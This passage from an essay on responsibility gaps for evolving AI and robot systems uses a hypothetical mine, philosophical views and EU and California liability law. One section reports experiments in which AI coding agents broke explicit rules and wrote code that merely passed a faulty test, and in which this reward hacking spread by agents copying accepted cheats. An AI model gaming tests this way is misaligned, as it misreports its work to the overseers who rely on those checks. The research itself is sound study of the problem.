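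We could hold the group responsible instead. The ten crews had a lot of control together, though each had little, and they could easily have agreed to ignore metal. Thousands of strangers who upload models have no such way to decide together. Group responsibility can also be unfair to individuals, because a crew that always ignored metal doesn't deserve the same blame as one that kept every robot with a full hopper.

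The company also can't ensure that exactly one person is responsible every time, at least while everyone's choices still matter. *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making* (2025) proves that when people decide one after another and each contributes meaningfully, more than one of them will sometimes be responsible. The company could let a single manager choose all the parents, but she would know less about the tunnels than the crews do.

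### The duty to get organised

Suppose a tree falls on a hiker, and three strangers nearby could lift it only together. None of them is excused by being unable to lift it alone, because each could have called the other two. People who individually lack control may therefore have a duty to organise so that they gain it together. Jiang and Naumov study a related formal concept they call higher-order responsibility. Roughly, a party can be responsible for letting a situation arise in which nobody would be responsible for the harm.

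A duty to organise can fail because everyone may wait for someone else to start, which is the same problem the duty is supposed to solve. The duty should therefore be strongest for whoever can organise the others most easily. *Principles to Practices for Responsible AI* (2020) similarly calls for a concrete division of labour, and says that the people involved must be able and willing to make it work.

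At the mine, the obvious organiser is the company. On Hugging Face, it is the website, which *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023) describes as a potential "chokepoint" for AI policy. Hugging Face could copy the parent's warnings onto every child's card. The people who write model-training software could do something similar. Laufer and colleagues suspect that such software produces the automatic wording they found, so changing a few templates might affect a very large number of models. Developers could delete the warnings or move to another website, but deleting a warning is deliberate, so it is easier to blame someone for that than for writing a short card.

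### Everyone responsible for everything

The philosopher Luciano Floridi proposes a more radical solution for outcomes that arise from an "invisible hand" of many local interactions, each of which may be harmless.

 

In *Faultless responsibility* (2016), Floridi asks how to allocate responsibility for such outcomes. *Reporting on Decision-Making Algorithms and some Related Ethical Questions* (2019) quotes his rule that each agent in a network is, by default, fully responsible for what the network causes, whatever that agent intended or knew. Floridi treats whether the agents deserve praise or punishment as a separate question.

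Under this rule, the laboratory, the company and every crew would each be fully responsible for the cut cable. The rule gives everyone a reason to pay attention to what the others are doing, and nobody can avoid responsibility by saying their share was small. But it treats the crew that ignored metal the same as the crews that favoured it. Whether this is unfair depends on what being responsible involves. Making a crew member pay the injured worker's full damages would be unfair, and he probably couldn't afford it. It seems reasonable, though, to expect every crew to attend a meeting about the accident and change how it chooses robots.

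Floridi's rule would be very hard to enforce among strangers. A victim would have to find everyone who contributed to a model, and a developer who uploaded one version years ago may be impossible to trace. The changes in licences on Hugging Face are discouraging, because developers who drop written terms that apply to them by name are unlikely to take much notice of a general responsibility for whatever the network does.

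### Cheating that spreads by imitation

The problem of many hands is hardest when each contribution is tiny, but sometimes a single acceptance has a large effect. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this in experiments with about 20,000 AI agents. Cheating spread because agents read and copied one another's work. The agents did not reproduce, and each used a released model whose internal settings stayed fixed.

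Vaid gave the agents programming problems in which one test was wrong, so a correct program would always fail it. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy the test and told agents to report any task they could not complete as specified. Of the agents working alone, 7 percent cheated. Others worked in teams and could read a file of their teammates' code, which an automatic check had labelled as accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat in the file, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work.

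A cheat could still do harm after it was rejected. In another experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the file also cheated. Vaid offers two explanations that could both be true: agents may treat acceptance as permission, and the file also shows them a method that passes the test.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each able to see the code of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each network. This time none of the code was labelled. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11 percent in the first round after the cheat to 30 percent three rounds later. In networks where honest agents posted warnings, it reached only 12 percent. In a separate experiment with teams, 20 percent of agents cheated after a warning about an unlabelled cheat, but 82 percent cheated after the same warning if the file had already labelled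 the cheat as accepted.

These results don't apply to every model or task. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test all 84 times it saw an accepted cheat. Most experiments used a single OpenAI model, every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, and Vaid usually planted the first cheat. In the networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule when they moved on to a second problem.

*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) extends the problem of many hands to systems in which many AI agents interact. In Vaid's experiments, though, one human decision mattered more than most of the agents' choices. This was the decision to include a sentence telling agents that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Of 68 agents that worked alone and saw this sentence, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that saw an empty file and not the sentence. In a company that ran such a team,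 whoever wrote the sentence and chose the automatic check would be more responsible than a user who accepted one bad program.

Imitation also makes it harder to undo a mistake. If a bad habit is inherited, the crews can stop breeding from that line. But removing the first robot that had it and all its descendants doesn't remove the habit from other robots that learned it by watching. A family tree wouldn't show how the habit spread, so an investigator would also need to know which robots had seen what.

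### What the crews should answer for

The crews' blame depends partly on whether they knew they were choosing parents. If the company told them only to send worn-out robots for recycling and keep the useful ones, they were in much the same position as John, who thought the button for the treadmill was a light switch. The company would then be to blame for giving them control over breeding without telling them.

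If they did know, they should have wondered what else they were breeding when they favoured metal. They didn't need to understand genotypes for that, just as a farmer doesn't need genetics to suspect that breeding only from the biggest bulls may produce difficult births. But a crew that knew this much and still missed the danger deserves only mild blame, because the edge showed no obvious sign of trouble from one week to the next, and the laboratory and the company were both better placed to find it.

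A crew that saw clear evidence is responsible for more than a tenth of a shared mistake. Suppose that in week 38 it found fresh cable insulation in a robot's hopper but kept the robot because the station was short of copper. The crew would have ignored a specific danger to people working nearby, and it would be seriously to blame even if the other nine crews had behaved perfectly.

The crews could also have done much more by speaking up than by choosing differently. A crew that quietly ignored metal for 40 weeks would have made only a small difference, but showing the insulation to a manager could have stopped the station that afternoon. So an account of what one crew could have changed should include what it could have reported as well as which robots it could have picked.

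Some crews may have had good reasons to keep quiet. If the company paid them a bonus for keeping the station stocked, it in effect added a second scoring rule to the laboratory's, and the crews who followed it did what their employer rewarded. If the company also punished people for stopping production, most of the blame for the crews' silence belongs to the managers who set those terms.

The injured worker may have belonged to one of the crews and helped choose the robot's ancestors. This shouldn't reduce his compensation if he knew no more than the others, because his choices had very little effect and only the company could have organised the crews. If his crew had reported the insulation and the manager had told them to carry on, the manager would have to explain why.

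## What if everyone has a good excuse?

Suppose everyone at the mine had done their job well. The laboratory gave points only for metal from marked scrap heaps and took points away for damaged equipment. It ran hundreds of simulated mines and told the company what it couldn't rule out. The company compared grippers every week, found the sharp edge in week 11 and asked about it. The laboratory then tried the new gripper on every type of cable in the mine, and the robots left all of them alone. The crews reported anything odd they saw. One night in week 40, a small rock fall dropped a live cable onto a scrap heap. A robot cut up the cable like any other scrap, injuring a worker.

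If we judge each party by what it knew and could do, nobody seems to be to blame. Many people would still feel that something is missing, and the remedy depends on what that is.

### Four things that could be missing

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, argue that philosophers have run several problems together under one name. They distinguish four gaps:

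- There is a culpability gap when people have legitimate excuses and nobody deserves blame for the harm. If people can count on having an excuse, they have less reason to be careful, and angry victims may look for a scapegoat. The remedy is to set standards of care in advance, so that nobody can pass off carelessness as bad luck.
- A moral accountability gap means that people can't explain to one another what they did and why. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci give the example of a doctor who can't tell a patient the reasons for a diagnosis that came from an AI system. At the mine, a manager may be able to say why she kept the robots running but not what the sharp edge was doing there. The worker needs to be able to question someone who understands the process. Readable software isn't enough, because perhaps only a few experts could make sense of it, months after the accident.
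- A public accountability gap concerns officials, who owe citizens a justification. Private contractors often do the technical work behind public decisions and may refuse to disclose it. If a mines inspectorate approved the robots because of results from the laboratory's secret simulator, it can't show that its approval was reasonable. It needs a right to inspect the simulator and publish what it finds.
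- An active responsibility gap exists before anything goes wrong. People who should be preventing harm don't realise that this is their job, or they lack the skill or motivation to do it. The remedy is to give them the task, the training and enough independence to resist pressure from their superiors.

Fixing one of these problems can leave the others unsolved. The inspectorate could publish every file it holds without helping the worker understand his accident, and a manager could explain the accident to him fully even though nobody has the job of preventing the next one.

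The careful mine may have had an active responsibility gap that nobody noticed. The laboratory studied the robots and the company looked after the tunnels, but perhaps nobody had the job of asking what a rock fall could do to a scrap heap. Each person could truthfully say that they did their job. Whether this excuses all of them depends on whether someone should have noticed the missing job, and the company was in the best position to notice it.

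### Who decides what counts as careful?

Some philosophers think AI raises no new problem here. Bridges occasionally collapse even though everyone took reasonable precautions, and we accept that no one is culpable. Simpson and Müller, whose view Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss, take the same position on AI. They would require its makers to reduce both the total risk and the risk to each person, and to make the tolerance for failure as low as technologically feasible. If a robot that meets this standard hurts someone, they think the resulting culpability gap is not a moral problem.

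Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some culpability gaps are unavoidable and acceptable. They object that engineers know what reasonable care means for a bridge, but people disagree about what it means for AI. They also worry that a standard of technological feasibility leaves the decision to technical experts. Courts in medical negligence cases have been moving away from relying only on professional opinion, because it can be biased or serve the profession's interests.

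At the mine, a computer scientist might think hundreds of simulations were plenty, while a miner would know that rocks fall and would ask why anyone put a scrap heap under a live cable. If nobody asked the miners, the laboratory and the company were probably less careful than they thought. That is a reason not to leave the standard to experts, but it doesn't show that every accident is somebody's fault. The rest of this section is about the case where the miners helped set the standard and didn't foresee the danger either.

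### Sparrow's case for not using such machines

In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. He argues that its programmers aren't responsible if they warned of its limits, or if it has learned to make choices they could neither predict nor control. The commander isn't responsible either if the machine really chose its own target. The machine can't be held responsible because nobody can punish it. Sparrow thinks a just war requires someone who can justly be held responsible for the deaths, so he concludes that using such weapons would be unethical.

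Sparrow compares autonomous weapons with child soldiers. A child soldier makes enough of his own decisions that his commander doesn't fully control him, but he is too young to be held responsible for them. Sparrow expects autonomous weapons to remain in the same position for the foreseeable future.

Part of his reasoning applies outside war. He says that we treat people like vermin if we kill them and no one accepts responsibility. An employer who puts workers next to dangerous machines and arranges for nobody to answer for the results shows some of the same disrespect.

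But Sparrow's argument doesn't cover the mine's robots. It concerns machines that act on their own "desires" and "values" and can revise them. If a weapon is merely unpredictable, he grants that it may be close enough to long-range artillery, where the officer who orders the firing accepts the risk that a shell will land in the wrong place. An evolved gripper is unpredictable in this way. So evolution alone doesn't create Sparrow's problem, though it could if it produced machines that chose their own goals.

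Sparrow also accepts that nobody can justly be held responsible for some accidents. He objects to methods that typically have this result. One blameless injury in 40 weeks is therefore not a reason to close the station. But an evolving process could produce a new surprise every year, perhaps a cut cable, then a jammed fan, then a blocked exit. Nobody could have foreseen any of these in detail, but by the third, the company can foresee that its process will injure people in ways nobody predicts. It then has to justify running the process at all, and it can't do that by saying that nobody could have known about the exit.

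### Is there really a gap?

Tigard (2020), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, denies that technology creates a responsibility gap. According to Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke (2023), in *Responsibility Before Freedom*, he thinks our practices of holding people responsible are flexible enough to deal with new machines. The mine accident gives his view some support, since inquiries, apologies and product recalls would all make sense after it. But an inquiry can't achieve much if nobody kept records, so flexible practices may not be enough.

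Peter Königs, as quoted by Champagne, accepts that responsibility gaps may arise but denies that we need to worry much about them. On his view, a gap can plausibly arise only if the harm wasn't due to carelessness or malice. Anyone who was negligent is still to blame, however autonomous the machine is, so people still have a reason to take care.

Champagne replies that an unproblematic responsibility gap makes no more sense than a calamity that bothers nobody. Responsibility is a good thing, he says, so its absence must be bad. This seems too quick. If a "gap" is bad by definition, Königs can say that the careful mine doesn't have one. We would still have to decide, without help from the definition, whether anything bad is left once the worker has his money and an explanation.

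Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, go further and argue that the idea of a responsibility gap is incoherent. They define a gap as a case in which blame is fitting but no human can be blamed. If blame is fitting, they say, there is a reason to blame someone, and there can be a reason to do something only if it is possible. So blame can't be fitting if blaming someone is impossible.

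The argument works for their definition but not for all others. *Responsibility gaps*, an overview of the debate, defines a gap as a mismatch between how much responsibility we can assign under the leading theories and how much we should assign according to our firm intuitions. Such a mismatch is coherent, because our intuitions could be wrong.

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks also explain why people might see gaps that aren't there. People sometimes forget that terrible things can happen without anyone being at fault, or overlook those who are indirectly to blame, such as designers or regulators. They also sometimes reason that a human who did the same thing would be guilty. A miner who cut up a live cable would be careless because he knows what a live cable is, but the robot doesn't know. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks would compare it with a young child, whom nobody would blame.

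It could also seem that nobody deserves blame when we just can't find the person who does. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) proposes replacing the concept of responsibility gaps with two more precise ones, "epistemic responsibility gaps", which concern knowledge, and "control misalignments". For example, if the company had lost the inspection reports for its evolved machine, everyone might appear to have a good excuse only because nobody could check.

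### A lack of control

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks think the real danger is a control gap. An agent has one if its actual control over what it does falls short of the moral control it should have, or should at least imitate. In practice, such an agent exposes other people to more risk than is acceptable for an agent of its kind. A drunk driver has a control gap even if he gets home safely. The people who design, make and regulate machines have a duty to close the machines' control gaps, and they can fail in this duty even if no accident happens.

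This describes an evolving system better than an account that starts with the accident. A population that was safe enough in week 1 can develop a control gap by week 20 even if nobody changes anything, so a single check at the start can't fulfil the duty.

It would also be hard to show that there is no control gap. Suppose the miners and the company agree that at most 1 released robot in 100,000 may be dangerous. To show with 95 percent confidence that the station meets this limit, they would need about 300,000 harmless robots in a row, which would take the station 41 years to build.

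Two of the remedies that Veluwenkamp and Hindriks suggest don't depend on knowing this number. The company could put up safety barriers or restrict where and when the robots work. If no robot may enter a tunnel while people are in it, a dangerous gripper is much less likely to hurt anyone, whatever its shape. The other two are to give people meaningful human control over the machines and to turn the machines into real moral agents, but the latter is not an option for a mining company.

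Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke object that low risk doesn't excuse wrongdoing. An employee who makes far fewer mistakes than his colleagues is still responsible if he does something wrong. But that employee did something wrong, whereas nobody at the careful mine did, and a robot isn't capable of wrongdoing. The objection is stronger against a company that treats a good safety record as a reason not to investigate.

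### Too many people to ask

Kiener thinks the trouble with AI is an abundance of responsible people. Like the lorry driver, these people have to answer for a harm whether or not they deserve blame. On his view, someone must answer if she caused or contributed to the harm and had an obligation to guard against harm of that type. The laboratory, the company and the crews all meet both conditions, and the inspectorate probably does too. Kiener says that even a very small contribution is enough, though it may make the duty to answer less stringent.

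The worker can't realistically question dozens of people, but picking out a few would be arbitrary. Kiener's solution is for someone to take responsibility, which permits others to direct their questions to her. This avoids the main difficulty with the "blank check" that Champagne and Tonkens proposed. Nobody has to create guilt by signing a document, because the person who steps forward already had to answer for the accident.

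Kiener adds that if a society has a fair way of making people answer, it is unclear why it would also need blame, unless an inquiry finds that someone was at fault. This seems right for the careful mine. But on his view, an answer can be too easy to give. He thinks that when the facts are known, it can be enough for the driver to say that he did his best and that the failure was beyond his control. A company could say this after the cable, the fan and the exit, so it should also say what it will change.

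Others would use a principle to narrow down who is responsible. Gong (2025), in *Closing the Responsibility Gap*, would allocate responsibility mainly to people who voluntarily did something that made the situation uncontrolled and who expected to benefit personally. This fits evolution well, because the laboratory and the company both chose to let an unpredictable process run and hoped to profit from it. Gong says that, in theory, every responsibility gap involves at least one such person, but a charity might evolve robots to clear landmines without anyone expecting to benefit personally. We could count the staff's salaries as a personal benefit, but then the requirement of personal benefit would exclude hardly anyone.

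Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke hold the user responsible. They argue that someone has a right to act freely in a society only if he can recognise the same right in others and face blame for violating it. Machines can't do this, so a machine may act only on a right that its user lends it, and the user answers for what it does. In the mine, the company would be lending the robots its own right to work in the tunnels. This is a good reason to send the worker's questions and his bill to the company first.

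It is less convincing as a reason to blame a careful company, because of an objection that Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke make against a rival view. A traveller who knows tourists sometimes get mugged and takes sensible precautions isn't responsible for being mugged. The company risked other people's safety and not just its own, so it needed a better justification than the traveller did, but if it had one, it isn't to blame.

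### Could the robot answer for itself?

In February 2017, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider eventually giving the most sophisticated autonomous robots the legal status of "electronic persons", responsible for making good any damage they cause. The resolution also suggested compulsory insurance and a compensation fund.

The idea of an electronic person has a precedent in companies, which are legal persons that can own property, sign contracts and pay damages although they have no feelings. If a long chain of people contributed to an accident, a victim might find it much easier to claim from a single electronic person than to work out who did what.

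But a robot owns nothing unless someone gives it money. If the law required the mining company to put 10,000 euros into an account for each robot, the account would work like a small insurance policy. If a worker with 200,000 euros of losses could claim only from that account, he would be worse off than if he could sue the company. Critics such as Joanna Bryson warned that people could use electronic persons to shield themselves from liability. A company's directors also have a reason to prevent harm, because they don't want the company to lose money, but an account gives the robot no such reason.

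With evolving robots, it is also unclear who the electronic person would be. If the station takes robots apart and reuses their components, parts of the robot that cut the cable may be in a dozen other robots by the time a court hears the case. Its offspring have the same gripper but did not cut the cable. The law could treat the whole population as one person, but that would amount to a compensation fund for everything the station builds.

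Sparrow argues that we can punish a machine only if it can suffer, and in a way that would make us feel we had wronged it if it turned out to be innocent. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* calls the resulting worry about autonomous weapons the "no appropriate subject of punishment" objection. Tigard replies, in a passage that Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke quote, that AI systems can't suffer as we do but might learn from the consequences of their mistakes.

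An evolving population can "learn" in this sense if the company stops harmful robots from breeding. This is sensible, but it repairs the process without making anyone answer for the accident. It can also backfire, as Charles Ofria's test did, by favouring robots that do damage only where nobody sees it.

More than 150 experts opposed electronic personality in an open letter in 2018, and the Commission didn't take it up. In October 2020, the Parliament itself said that AI systems didn't need legal personality, because the harm they cause nearly always results from someone building, deploying or interfering with them.

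### Should we welcome some gaps?

A few philosophers think it can be good if nobody is responsible. John Danaher argues in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* that people often have to choose between options that are all morally bad in some way, and that responsibility for such choices is a heavy burden. Someone deciding which of two patients gets the last hospital bed may feel guilty whatever she does. Letting a machine decide could spare her this, but only if we accept that nobody is fully responsible for the decision.

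Munch, Mainz and Bjerring (2023) give a reason that applies even without a tragic choice or guilty feelings. They imagine that your daughter Anna and a girl called Dora have injured each other in a fight. One attacked and the other defended herself, and nobody will ever find out which was which. You would still hope that Anna wasn't the attacker. So it seems bad for people to be responsible for wrongdoing, even if they never suffer for it. If officials and a computer would make the same number of mistakes in deciding who gets welfare payments, this is one reason to prefer the computer. Munch and colleagues don't claim that it outweighs the opposing reasons.

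These arguments don't help much with the mine, because no one there faced a tragic choice between a cable and something else. When an evolutionary process does involve such choices, people usually make them when they write the fitness function. If a hospital evolved a program to allocate beds, someone would still have to decide how many points to give for saving a younger patient rather than an older one, and that decision would apply to thousands of patients at once.

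Relief from responsibility also mostly benefits engineers and managers, while the miners bear the risk. And as Veluwenkamp and Hindriks point out, someone who sets up a machine in order to escape blame is indirectly to blame for what it does.

### Who pays when nobody is at fault

Society can compensate the victim of an accident even if nobody was at fault. New Zealand has had a national scheme since 1974 that covers accidental injuries regardless of who caused them. In return, injured people mostly give up the right to sue for compensation. Under such a scheme, the worker wouldn't have to prove anything about grippers or scoring rules.

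Compulsory insurance would put the cost on the people who run evolving machines instead of on everyone. But it pays only if the victim can find an insured operator. A fund can cover victims who can't, as Britain's Motor Insurers' Bureau does for victims of uninsured and hit-and-run drivers. Such a fund would be particularly useful for machines or programs that reproduce outside anyone's premises, since it may be impossible to tell whose they are.

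A levy on every robot could pay for the fund. If a station builds 7,300 robots a year and causes one injury every four years, and each injury costs 400,000 euros, the levy would have to be about 14 euros per robot. This is cheap, but a flat levy gives nobody a reason to be careful. Like an insurer, the fund should charge more for stations that don't inspect, or it could recover its costs from anyone who turns out to have been negligent.

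Santoni de Sio and Mecacci point out that even under a generous liability scheme, a company with enough money may simply pay, and people who take a bad risk but happen not to hurt anyone won't be penalised. They fear that lawmakers who concentrate on who pays will neglect how to prevent accidents.

Suppose two workers suffer the same injury and each receives 400,000 euros, which covers all their losses. The first was hurt in a rock fall that nobody could have prevented, and the second because a manager ignored a report of cable insulation in a robot's hopper. The second has a complaint that the first doesn't, and the money doesn't settle it. He can reasonably resent what the manager did and want her to admit it. If the fund pays him and closes the file, nobody may ever find out that she ignored the report. So even when the fund pays without asking about fault, someone should still ask.

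The worker at the careful mine is in a third position. Nobody wronged him, so nobody owes him an apology for wrongdoing, and blaming someone anyway would be unfair. But he doesn't know this until someone investigates and tells him. *Reactive Attitudes and AI-Agents* examines, from the victim's side, how people can make sense of harm for which nobody can justly be held responsible. It gives an important role to reactive attitudes, such as resentment and forgiveness. A worker who knows only that a machine hurt him can't tell whether resentment is appropriate or whom to resent.

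He will also want to know whether it could happen again. To answer that, the company has to find out how the cable got onto the heap and why a robot that had left every cable alone in the tests cut this one. Once it knows, it can't use the same excuse again, so if another rock fall drops another cable onto a heap that nobody has moved, someone will be to blame.

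## How does the law divide liability today?

No statute seems to have been written for machines that evolve, so the injured miner's lawyer would have to use laws meant for other things. The most general of these is negligence law, to which California added a short statute on AI in 2025. The European Union has rewritten its rules on defective products, partly to deal with machines that keep learning.

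In a negligence claim, the miner has to prove that someone failed to take reasonable care and that this caused his injury. The injury must also be of a kind that a reasonable person would have foreseen. Judges, like philosophers, have therefore had to decide how finely to divide kinds of harm. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workmen left a manhole open in an Edinburgh street, covered by a tent and surrounded by paraffin lamps. A lamp fell into the hole while an eight-year-old boy was playing there, and the paraffin vapour exploded and burned him badly. The explosion was unforeseeable, but anyone could have expected a child to burn himself on a lamp, and the House of Lords held that this was enough. A court that took the same approach to the mine would ask whether a careful laboratory would have expected its robots to damage equipment for the metal, and wouldn't require anyone to have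 predicted a gripper that shears cables.

### California's AB 316

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), in force since January 2026, bars defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. It defines AI broadly, as any engineered or machine-based system that can infer from its input how to produce outputs that affect physical or virtual environments. A robot that works out from its sensors which metal to cut would almost certainly qualify. The station probably would too, since it turns last week's scores into new designs. The laboratory developed the system and the company used it, so neither could argue that the robots caused the harm on their own.

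This may change few verdicts. In *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), the California Senate Judiciary Committee knew of no defendant who had won with such a defence. Its one example of an attempt was a Canadian case in which Air Canada's chatbot had told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected this and ordered the airline to pay him $812.02. AB 316 also doesn't make it easier to prove a case, as the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, a supporter of the bill, pointed out to the committee.

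Two business groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, opposed an earlier version of the bill. They feared courts would read it as excluding any evidence about what an AI system had done. The final text allows defendants to raise every other defence and to present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of other people.

A laboratory that can no longer argue that the process acted by itself can therefore still argue that nobody could have known what the process would do. Under the California Supreme Court's decision in *Ballard v. Uribe* (1986), a judge and a jury would consider this argument at different levels of detail. A judge deciding whether the laboratory owed the miner any duty of care would ask a broad question, such as whether putting poorly tested machines among workers tends to injure them. A jury deciding whether the laboratory was careless would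 look at the particular facts, and might well accept the argument if no one had ever seen the trait before.

The plea is weaker than the one AB 316 abolished, because it concerns what people knew. To support it, the laboratory would have to show what its engineers had read and what their simulations had found, and the miner's lawyer could use the same documents to show what they had missed. A firm that admits it could not predict its own robots also gives the jury a reason to ask why it didn't test them more or have someone watch them. Harm that no one could foresee in week 1 may be easy to foresee in week 38, when a crew finds cable insulation in a hopper. The plea should still succeed in a case like the careful mine, where people looked hard for dangers and a falling rock caused one they had missed.

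The fault of other people could matter more in practice. In California, an injured employee normally receives workers' compensation without proving fault and in return can't sue his employer for negligence. The miner would therefore sue the laboratory, which would blame the company. Suppose he has lost $300,000 in wages and medical bills, and a jury values his pain at another $200,000. The jury finds the laboratory 60 percent at fault and the company 40 percent. A careless defendant there can owe all of the financial loss but only its own share of the damages for pain. Leaving aside the benefits he has already received, the laboratory would owe $420,000, and the miner would never recover the other $80,000. The laboratory would owe $340,000 if it persuaded the jury that the company was 80 percent at fault.

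### Who made the robot?

European product liability is strict. Under *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, the miner has to prove that the product was defective, that he suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. He can claim for his injury, but the company can't claim for its cable, because the directive doesn't cover property used only for professional purposes.

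Under these rules, both software and digital manufacturing files are products. A digital manufacturing file is a template with the information that automated machinery needs to make an object, and a robot's genotype fits that description well. The directive also counts anyone who makes a product for their own use as a manufacturer. The mining company's station built the robots, so the company is probably their legal manufacturer. The laboratory is the manufacturer of the software that evolves them. The crews are not liable under these rules because they made nothing.

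If both products were defective, the miner can claim the full amount from either firm, which can then try to recover part of it from the other. The laboratory can't reduce what it owes him by blaming the company, though in California it could do so for part of the damages. The laboratory's contract makes the company solely responsible, but no contract can limit the injured person's claim. Non-commercial open-source software is exempt, so a hobbyist who uploads a modified model to Hugging Face will often fall outside the directive.

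A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including the effect of any ability to keep learning or acquire new features after release. One of the directive's recitals, which guide interpretation but aren't binding as its articles are, adds that a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for harm that behaviour causes. This is close to the argument that someone who chooses a method for its surprises can't use a surprise as a complete excuse. A miner is surely entitled to expect that an inspection robot won't cut live cables, so one that did would very probably count as defective.

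The manufacturer can escape liability by proving that the defect probably didn't exist when the product first went on the market or into use. This defense won't help the company, because the robot already had its sharp edge when it left the station. Whether it helps the laboratory depends on what the court calls the defect. The edge appeared after the handover, but the scoring rule had rewarded metal from any source since week 1.

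The laboratory also loses this defence if the defect lies in software that is still within its control, or in the lack of an update needed for safety. The ability to send updates counts as control. So a laboratory that could have sent the station a corrected scoring rule in week 30, and didn't, would have trouble blaming what evolved in the meantime. However, a laboratory could limit its liability by giving up the ability to send updates, and then nobody could easily correct the rule.

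### Products that change after release

The mine's robots are mostly new products, since the station builds new ones every week. But an evolutionary process could write new control software for robots already at work. The directive then requires a court to ask whether the change is a "substantial modification". Product safety rules may set the threshold for this. If they don't, a change is substantial when it meets two conditions. It must alter the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's first risk assessment did not foresee, and it must create a new hazard, change the nature of the existing one or increase the risk.

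Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control, and then supplies it or puts it to use, takes on a manufacturer's liability. The ten-year period in which victims can normally claim also starts again. An AI system's continuous learning can by itself substantially modify a product, and the law may then treat the product as newly released, according to DataGuidance, a legal information service.

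It is less clear who has modified a product that changes by itself. Izquierdo Grau (2026), in *Manufacturer's liability for continuous product learning*, remarks that the directive contains little about such learning. If the laboratory can still update the software, the change probably stays within its control, and the laboratory remains liable as the manufacturer. If it can't, the best candidate is the company, which keeps the process running and installs the results. A court might also have to decide whether the laboratory foresaw every later change if its risk assessment included a sentence such as "the software will change". It would be odd if such a vague sentence were enough.

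The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI systems, raises a similar problem, though it mostly regulates safety rather than compensation. A high-risk system needs a new assessment after a substantial modification, but *Recital 128* makes an exception for systems that keep learning, if the provider determined the changes in advance and the original assessment covered them. A laboratory can't determine in advance which grippers will evolve. It could set a limit, such as a minimum thickness of three millimetres for printed edges, and have the station reject any design that breaks it. Regulators might accept such limits in place of a list of changes, but the recital's wording doesn't settle this.

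### Defects that nobody could have discovered

A manufacturer is also not liable if it proves that no one could have discovered the defect, given the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge at the time. This is the closest European defence to arguing that the system evolved that way. The manufacturer has to keep up with new knowledge for as long as the product remains within its control.

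The defence is much narrower than it sounds, because the manufacturer's own knowledge doesn't matter. In *Commission v United Kingdom* (1997), a case about the same defence in the previous directive, the Court of Justice held that the most advanced knowledge counts as long as it was accessible. Eiben and colleagues published their warning in 2021 about robots that take property apart for materials, so the laboratory could hardly argue that the danger was undiscoverable. The company could hardly argue that either, because anyone who looked at a gripper could see the edge.

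The careful mine shows how far this law departs from blame. Despite the precautions, no one tested what a robot would do with a live cable lying on a scrap heap. Perhaps no reasonable person would have thought of that test. But the defence depends on whether the defect was discoverable, and anyone who had thought of the test could have done it in an afternoon. The company would probably have to pay, even though it would have a good chance of winning a negligence case.

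Governments can remove the defence. A member state that already denies it to manufacturers may keep doing so if it notifies the European Commission by 9 December 2026. Any member state may also remove it later for specific categories of products, if this serves the public interest and is proportionate. A country could do this for machines that evolve, where undiscovered defects are an ordinary result of the method. Manufacturers would object that they can't price a risk that nobody can discover, and insurers might agree.

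An evolved robot will also be hard to explain in court. If the miner's claim is plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, in an understandable form if necessary. If the company refuses, the court must presume that the robot was defective. The court must also presume a defect, or that the defect caused the injury, if the miner shows that this is likely and technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove fully. But the company only has to disclose evidence it has. If it never recorded which robots descended from which, it has no family tree to disclose, and the miner has to rely on the presumption for complex cases, which may not be enough.

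### Which rules apply when

The directive applies to products that firms put on the market or into use after 8 December 2026. The original text said 9 December, which would have left products released that day under neither the new rules nor the old ones. A correction, set out in the Council of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853*, closed the gap. Each robot has its own date of first use, so one day could matter at the mine. If the station had opened on 9 March 2026, week 40 would begin on 7 December. Robots that started work on the first two days of that week would come under the old directive, and those that started later would come under the new one.

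Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the rules into national law. If a country is late, an injured person there generally can't rely on the directive against a private company, although judges must interpret existing national law in line with it as far as they can.

In 2022, the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on fault. It would have let courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused an AI system's output. In February 2025, the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Claims that an operator was careless therefore still depend on national law, which differs between countries.

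The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems are also late. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). The European Union also tried to narrow the term "safety component", which helps determine which systems are high-risk, to AI that could endanger people or property. Control software for a robot that works beside miners might well qualify. The delay also affects compensation, because a victim can establish a presumption of defect by showing that a product violated a mandatory safety rule. Until the AI Act's rules apply, a victim relying on that presumption has to point to a different rule.

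### California's suit against OpenAI

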